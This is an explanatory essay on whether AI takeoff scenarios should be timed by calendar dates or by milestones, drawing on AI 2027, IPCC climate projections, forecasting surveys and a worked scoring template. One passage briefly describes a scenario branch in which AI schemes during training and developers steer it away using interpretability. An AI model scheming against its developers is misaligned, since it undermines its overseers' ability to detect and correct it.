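The largest difference is between the two branches that start in the same month. In the fast branch, AI invents a way of learning that needs about a thousandth as much data. In the slow branch, AI learns on the job and has to wait for experience to build up. So Dean's view of takeoff speed depended much more on which methods work than on the year.

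The leading company's computing power has a surprisingly small effect on the length of takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected OpenBrain to have the equivalent of about 10 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in 2027. Dean gives the leading company 400 million in early 2033. That is forty times as many, yet the gap between the coder and superintelligence is only about a month shorter than in *AI 2027*. This is partly because Dean's company spends two months working out how to make its new AI care about people before training it.

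The year matters more for what happens during takeoff. In *AI 2027*, China gets close to the leader by stealing a model. In Dean's fast branch, Chinese spies pass on the code, but the code isn't enough, because the American model took more than six months to train on data from a huge number of users. The companies had spent years gathering that data, and a writer couldn't assume they had it in a story set in 2027.

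In Dean's slow branch, the later date also lengthens the interval. He wrote that superintelligence would have followed the coder after about 18 months by default. But when China's chip production puts it ahead in 2034, the United States begins to sabotage Chinese companies more openly. China retaliates and blockades Taiwan, which cuts the supply of new AI chips to the United States by 40%. The sabotage slows both countries, and takeoff lasts more than two years. If takeoff had started in 2027, China would not have had time to build the chip industry that provoked the conflict.

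The extra years help with safety too. In the slow branch, interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, is a mature technique, and developers can detect scheming during training and steer the AI away from it. They can do this because researchers have worked on the same basic kind of AI for about ten years. In the fast branch the method of learning is new, and the attempt to make the AI safe mostly fails. A later takeoff therefore doesn't make developers better prepared if they build a different kind of AI.

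### How uncertain the intervals are

On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years to get from automated coder to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of ten years, "or maybe a bit more". This uncertainty also makes the year the milestone arrives matter more. A six-month takeoff would probably end under the same president, laws and chip supply it began with, but a ten-year takeoff would outlast most of them.

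Subtracting one published date from another can also give the wrong interval. Lifland's medians at the time were 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Both the wait for the coder and the wait after it could be very long, so the median of the total wait is well above the sum of the two medians.

Suppose, for example, that the first milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in four years and a 40% chance of arriving in eight. Whichever date it arrives, the second milestone follows one year later with 60% probability and three years later with 40%. The second milestone then has a 36% chance of arriving in five years, 24% in seven, 24% in nine and 16% in eleven. Its median is seven years, three years after the first milestone's median of four, but the most likely interval is one year. An author who used the three-year gap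 between the medians would make takeoff too slow, even though the interval doesn't depend on when the first milestone arrives.

### What climate scientists do

Climate scientists also choose between dates and milestones, and they have been able to test the assumption that what follows a milestone doesn't depend on the year it arrives. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reports many effects by how much the planet has warmed since the late nineteenth century rather than by year. According to the physical science volume of its Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, a heat extreme that used to occur about once in ten years occurs about 4.1 times in ten years at 1.5°C of warming and 5.6 times at 2°C. These figures don't include a date for reaching 2°C, and that date depends largely on how much greenhouse gas people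 emit.

Scientists check this by running climate models with different emissions. Some runs reach 2°C decades earlier than others, but heat extremes at that level of warming are much the same, because they respond quickly to global temperature. The level of warming is therefore a good guide to heat extremes, whatever the year.

Sea level is different because the deep ocean and the ice sheets go on responding to warming for centuries. Its height therefore depends on how long the planet has been warm as well as on how warm it is. As a crude illustration, suppose the sea rises by 2 millimetres a year for each degree of warming. If warming increases steadily from 1°C to 2°C over 20 years, the sea rises by 60 millimetres. If the same warming takes 40 years, the sea rises by 120 millimetres.

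The IPCC gives its main sea-level projections by year and emissions pathway. By 2100, the likely rise since 1995–2014 is 0.28–0.55 metres under very low emissions and 0.63–1.01 metres under very high emissions. When it projects sea level for a given amount of warming, it also specifies a period of time. Over 2,000 years, the sea would rise by about 2 to 3 metres if warming were limited to 1.5°C, and by 2 to 6 metres if it were limited to 2°C.

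AI's abilities are a little like temperature in this comparison. Some consequences depend mainly on what AI can do, such as how quickly it can find flaws in a given piece of software. Other things build up over time, as sea level does, such as the number of chips and robots, regulators' experience and the amount of safety research. But AI forecasters are in a much weaker position than climate scientists because they have no well-tested theory of takeoff and no past takeoffs to compare. People may also act differently because they expect a milestone in a particular year, while expectations have no effect on how fast ice melts.

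### Which claims can move along the calendar

An author who wants to leave a milestone's date open can keep the interval before a later event if that event depends only on a process that starts at the milestone and takes about as long in any year. Examples are a medical study that has to follow patients for two years after AI designs a drug, and a software improvement that AI can make with its existing chips, as long as the remaining problems are about as hard as they would have been earlier. The author can also keep the order of milestones when their definitions determine it.

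Other claims need a new estimate whenever the milestone moves by more than a year or two. They include how many copies of an AI a company can run, how far behind its rivals are, how soon factories can fill with robots and how quickly a government reacts. An author can keep such a claim in an undated scenario by stating the condition it depends on. For example, "nine months later" may be right for only one of 2027 and 2035, but adding "if the company has at least ten million H100s and needs no more" means it can be true in either year.

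Elections and the dates when laws take effect or treaties expire can't move with the milestone, so an author who leaves the year open can't use them to explain why something happens.

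## Can one scenario use both clocks?

A scenario can use different clocks for different events. Elections and the expiry of laws can keep their calendar dates while takeoff events are timed from a milestone. A story with dates throughout can also come with tools that help readers work out where they are in the story when the dates slip. Forecasters have tried several combinations, which differ in how easily people can check them, how well they age and what readers understand.

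### A dated story with a panel of measures

*AI 2027* has calendar headings, but a panel beside the text shows measures that change as the reader scrolls. For 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the cost of the AI computing hardware in use at $1 trillion worldwide and $200 billion at OpenBrain. In the scenario, AI uses 33 of the 1,340 gigawatts of US power capacity, or about 2.5%.

Readers can use the panel to find their place in the story without relying on the dates. If AI's share of US power capacity reaches 2.5% in 2028, the world is, on that measure, where the story was in 2026. With several measures, readers can also see when parts of the story are moving at different speeds, which re-dating would hide.

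The story also gives a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, which helps readers separate the amount of research a step needs from the time it takes. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that if people would run into hard limits after 5 to 10 years of research, AI with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in about 18 to 37 days. A reader who expects a multiplier of only 10 can calculate a time of six months to a year.

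A panel adds little to the length of a story, but the 2026 figures have no ranges, so they look more certain than they are.

### The same kind of story at several dates

After critics objected to the title of *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland said the team hoped to set future scenarios later and perhaps communicate its range of dates better. Team members have since written two stories with later dates, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* and *AI 2040: Plan A*. But the three stories weren't designed to cover the team's forecasts, and *Plan A* is a recommendation.

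Such a set could take its dates from the forecast Lifland gave on AXRP. He gave a 20% chance that the automated coder would arrive by about the end of 2027, a 50% chance by 2032, and a 75% chance by the late 2030s or perhaps 2040. Stories set at those three dates would cover the middle of his forecast, but he left a 25% chance that the milestone would come after the last of them.

Several stories are easier to test than one if they predict different values for the same measure. Suppose the early story has AI doubling the pace of research by the end of 2027, while the later ones have it adding only 20%. A good measurement then would favour either the early story or the later ones. With a single story, readers would have to guess what a slower world would look like. The author would need to give each story a probability in advance, because otherwise they could later claim credit for whichever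 came closest.

A set of stories should also stay useful longer, because authors can change the probabilities without rewriting the stories. When the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later and then earlier again, the team could have shifted probability from one story to another. The main drawback is the extra work, since the team spent more than a year on *AI 2027*, and a story set in 2040 would need its own chips, companies and politics. Readers would also have three times as much to read, and many would probably finish only one story.

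The AI Futures Project has a simpler way to show where a story's dates fall within its forecasts. Its home page shows curves of when each team member thinks AI will fully automate software engineering, with a bracket marking the timelines of the five plans in *AI 2040*. Without reading another scenario, readers can see that the stories cover only part of the forecast range.

### Models with adjustable dates

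The AI Futures Project's interactive model lets readers change its assumptions and see how the dates move. In August 2026, the group also published a simpler version with three inputs: how much AI speeds up coding today (u₀), how much it would speed up coding when the automated coder arrives (u₁), and how many months the extra speed takes to double (D). The wait is then

D × log₂((u₁ − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

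months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already doubled coding speed, that the automated coder would make it 20 times as fast, and that the extra speed doubled every five months. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. A reader who thinks AI makes coding only 1.5 times as fast today gets October 2028. If she accepts Kokotajlo's other numbers but expects a doubling every three and a half months, she gets November 2027.

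This is probably the best format for understanding why two forecasters disagree, because a reader can change one assumption at a time. Anyone can also keep it current by entering new data, which takes minutes. When the start date moves, the full model recalculates takeoff, which the re-dating formula can't do.

Checking an old forecast is harder because the model keeps changing. In August 2026 the group updated it to include the time companies need to retrain AI with new methods, and replaced an approximation that would have made the predicted date for the automated coder too early. Anyone grading an old forecast therefore needs a saved copy of it, not just the current website.

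Readers also have to distinguish what the model calculates from what its creators believe. In January 2026, Lifland's median was about a year and a half later than the model's date for the automated coder, and about a year and a half earlier than its date for AGI. The AI Futures Project thought that journalists and others had trouble following how its views and its model's results had changed. The wiki page *AI Futures Project* quotes an Astral Codex Ten item that called the results "hard to summarize", partly because the team members disagreed.

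The model also has no plot. Moving the automated coder from 2028 to 2035 changes the dates of later milestones, but it doesn't show who would be president then or whether China would have caught up in chips.

### Stages and indicators

Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, describes the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he could defend. It describes both mainly by what AI can do at each stage. Newman defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.

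In the slow scenario, AI gets better at self-contained problems with clear answers but struggles with messy work. It only doubles the pace of researchers looking for new ideas, and the breakthroughs they need come every few years. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but society is not drastically different. In the fast scenario, companies use AI to generate training data and run huge numbers of experiments. Breakthroughs let AI keep useful notes and learn from experience, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, become popular in 2026.

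Newman then looked for differences that the public could observe. He thought the most important one, how much AI speeds up AI research, might be invisible outside the leading companies. His indicators included:

- whether AI's progress in reasoning extends beyond maths, science and coding;
- whether people use AI for longer and longer tasks;
- whether AI spreads beyond enthusiasts who adapt their work to it;
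- whether spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically;
- whether at least one major breakthrough arrives each year.

If AGI was only a few years away, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

He worked out his earliest likely date for AGI from the stages that remained. He counted one major breakthrough in the two years or so between GPT-4 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. He thought AGI needed several more, which should take at least twice as long, so the earliest date was the end of 2028 unless researchers were lucky. Someone who agrees about what is missing but expects faster breakthroughs can change the date and keep the rest of the argument.

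When a reader questioned his estimates, Newman replied that he perhaps should have qualified the few calendar dates he gave. He mainly wanted people to think about the qualitative changes AI would have to go through, rather than treat its ability as a single rising number. His indicators don't depend on one test, so they can stay useful if a benchmark proves faulty, and they show what separates the two paths better than a pair of dates. But he hadn't tried to define "breakthrough", so two graders could reach different counts. His list is checkable largely because it includes the 2025 and 2026 deadlines.

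The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, published two scenarios for AI by 2035 and worked with Metaculus on forecasting questions tied to key milestones, with a $5,000 prize pool for comments. The questions add checks without making the stories more exact, and they let forecasters disagree about a milestone without judging the whole story. Somebody still has to write each question carefully and decide the answer when its date arrives.

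### Dated states of the world

A survey can fix the date and ask people what the world will be like then. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. On average, the experts gave rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer.

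The question has a definite date, and the panel will settle it by choosing the description that best matches 2030, so the forecast can be graded even where no test exists. But the meaning of the 23% is unclear. The survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description. Murphy and colleagues report the answer as a probability, while a summary quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it as a share of panelists. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will.

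A critic also objected to the descriptions, arguing that even the slow world included abilities well beyond those of current AI. A report co-author replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. The co-author defended the question but agreed to clarify the wording of the results.

The Forecasting Research Institute can also use the same descriptions without a date. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributes 67% of global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. These percentages are conditional on the pace of progress and don't measure how likely each pace is.

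For AGI, the institute fixed the milestone and asked experts for the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Asking whether AGI will arrive separately from when it will arrive lets experts allow for the possibility that it won't arrive this century. But readers who want the overall chance by 2050 have to multiply 0.8 by 0.5, which gives 40%. On this rough calculation, which treats the medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

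Surveys like this stay useful over time because the institute can repeat a question. Nine months after first asking how important AI would be in 2040, it asked again. Among experts who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. But keeping a panel together takes work, and a probability for each kind of world doesn't explain how people get there, as a story would.

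### A worked template

The same survey shows why a scenario about a distant milestone should include some early dated predictions. In spring 2026, experts' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. By 8 May, METR had measured just over three hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. AI was already close to the experts' year-end figure with more than seven months to go, at a time when nobody could yet check their forecasts for AGI.

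The following invented template, written at the end of 2026, combines early predictions with a milestone clock:

| Event | Clock | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| An AI on public sale completes 80% of a fixed set of week-long programming tasks | Calendar | 80% chance by the end of 2029 |
| AI automates coding at a leading company, as two outside evaluators confirm | Starting milestone | 10% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2031 and 90% by the end of 2040 |
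| AI automates all of the company's research | Interval after the milestone | Median 12 months, 80% range 3 to 48 months; add 1.5 months to the median for each year the milestone comes after 2031 |
| Congress renews a law that lets inspectors into AI companies | Calendar: the law expires on 30 June 2033 | 80% chance if AI has automated coding by then, 40% if it hasn't |

The story can still follow one path. AI automates coding in December 2031 and research a year later. Congress renews the law in June 2033, and in August inspectors discover that the company has hidden a serious safety problem. A note beside the law's expiry date marks it as fixed even if the milestone moves.

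Now suppose AI automates coding in December 2033, two years late. A simple way to score the probabilities is by squared error, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

| Event | What happens | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Week-long programming tasks | AI passes in November 2030 | 11 months late; squared error 0.64 |
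| Automated coding | December 2033 | Two years after the median but inside the 80% range; squared errors 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01 |
| Automated research | April 2035, 16 months after the milestone | One month later than the adjusted median of 15 months |
| Inspection law | Congress lets it expire in June 2033 | The 40% forecast applies; squared error 0.16 |

A story with only calendar dates would show only that automated research was 28 months late. The template shows that 24 of those months came from the late milestone and four from a longer interval, and that the author had allowed for three of those four. Readers would also have had a warning almost four years before the milestone arrived, when AI missed the programming target at the start of 2030.

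The grades also show which part of the plot has failed. Takeoff now begins after the law has expired, so the inspectors can't discover the hidden problem as the story describes. Moving every event by two years would hide this failure, because it would also move a vote whose deadline Congress had already set.

### The case against combining

Readers may remember only one date anyway, as they did with *AI 2027*. Even the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in a heading that experts' median forecast was for AGI "by 2050", leaving out the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. So newspapers are unlikely to keep four kinds of prediction apart, and would probably run a headline about the template saying that AI will take over coding in 2031.

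Ranges also take up space. The template needs ten probabilities and intervals for four events. One outside tracker found 53 claims to grade in *AI 2027*, which would need more than 130 numbers at the same rate. Lifland told AXRP that the team's next scenario would probably keep the main text at a similar length and put more material in expandable boxes and supplements. Putting the ranges there would keep the story readable, but fewer people would see them.

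An author can also make the ranges so wide that almost nothing counts as a mistake. The template's range of 3 to 48 months for automating research comes close to this. A scoring rule called the interval score discourages this by penalizing width. For an 80% range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range, and lower is better. The actual interval was 16 months, so the template scores 45, while a rival who predicted 6 to 24 months scores 18. If the interval had been 30 months, the rival would have scored 18 + 60 = 78, and the template's score of 45 would have been better.

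Graders can also check whether an author's ranges are too wide by counting how often outcomes fall outside them. With 20 independent predictions and well-calibrated 80% ranges, about four outcomes should fall outside, and the chance that none does is about 1%. With four predictions, that chance is 41%, so a perfect record is weak evidence that the ranges are too wide. Takeoff events also aren't independent, since one wrong assumption about chips can make several intervals too short at once. A scenario may therefore have too few independent ranges for a grader to judge, even if it has more ranges than a reader can follow.

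On AXRP, Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine. An author who attaches a range to every event risks losing that benefit. It would make more sense to give ranges only for the few events the plot depends on, and to tell readers that the other dates are there for the story.
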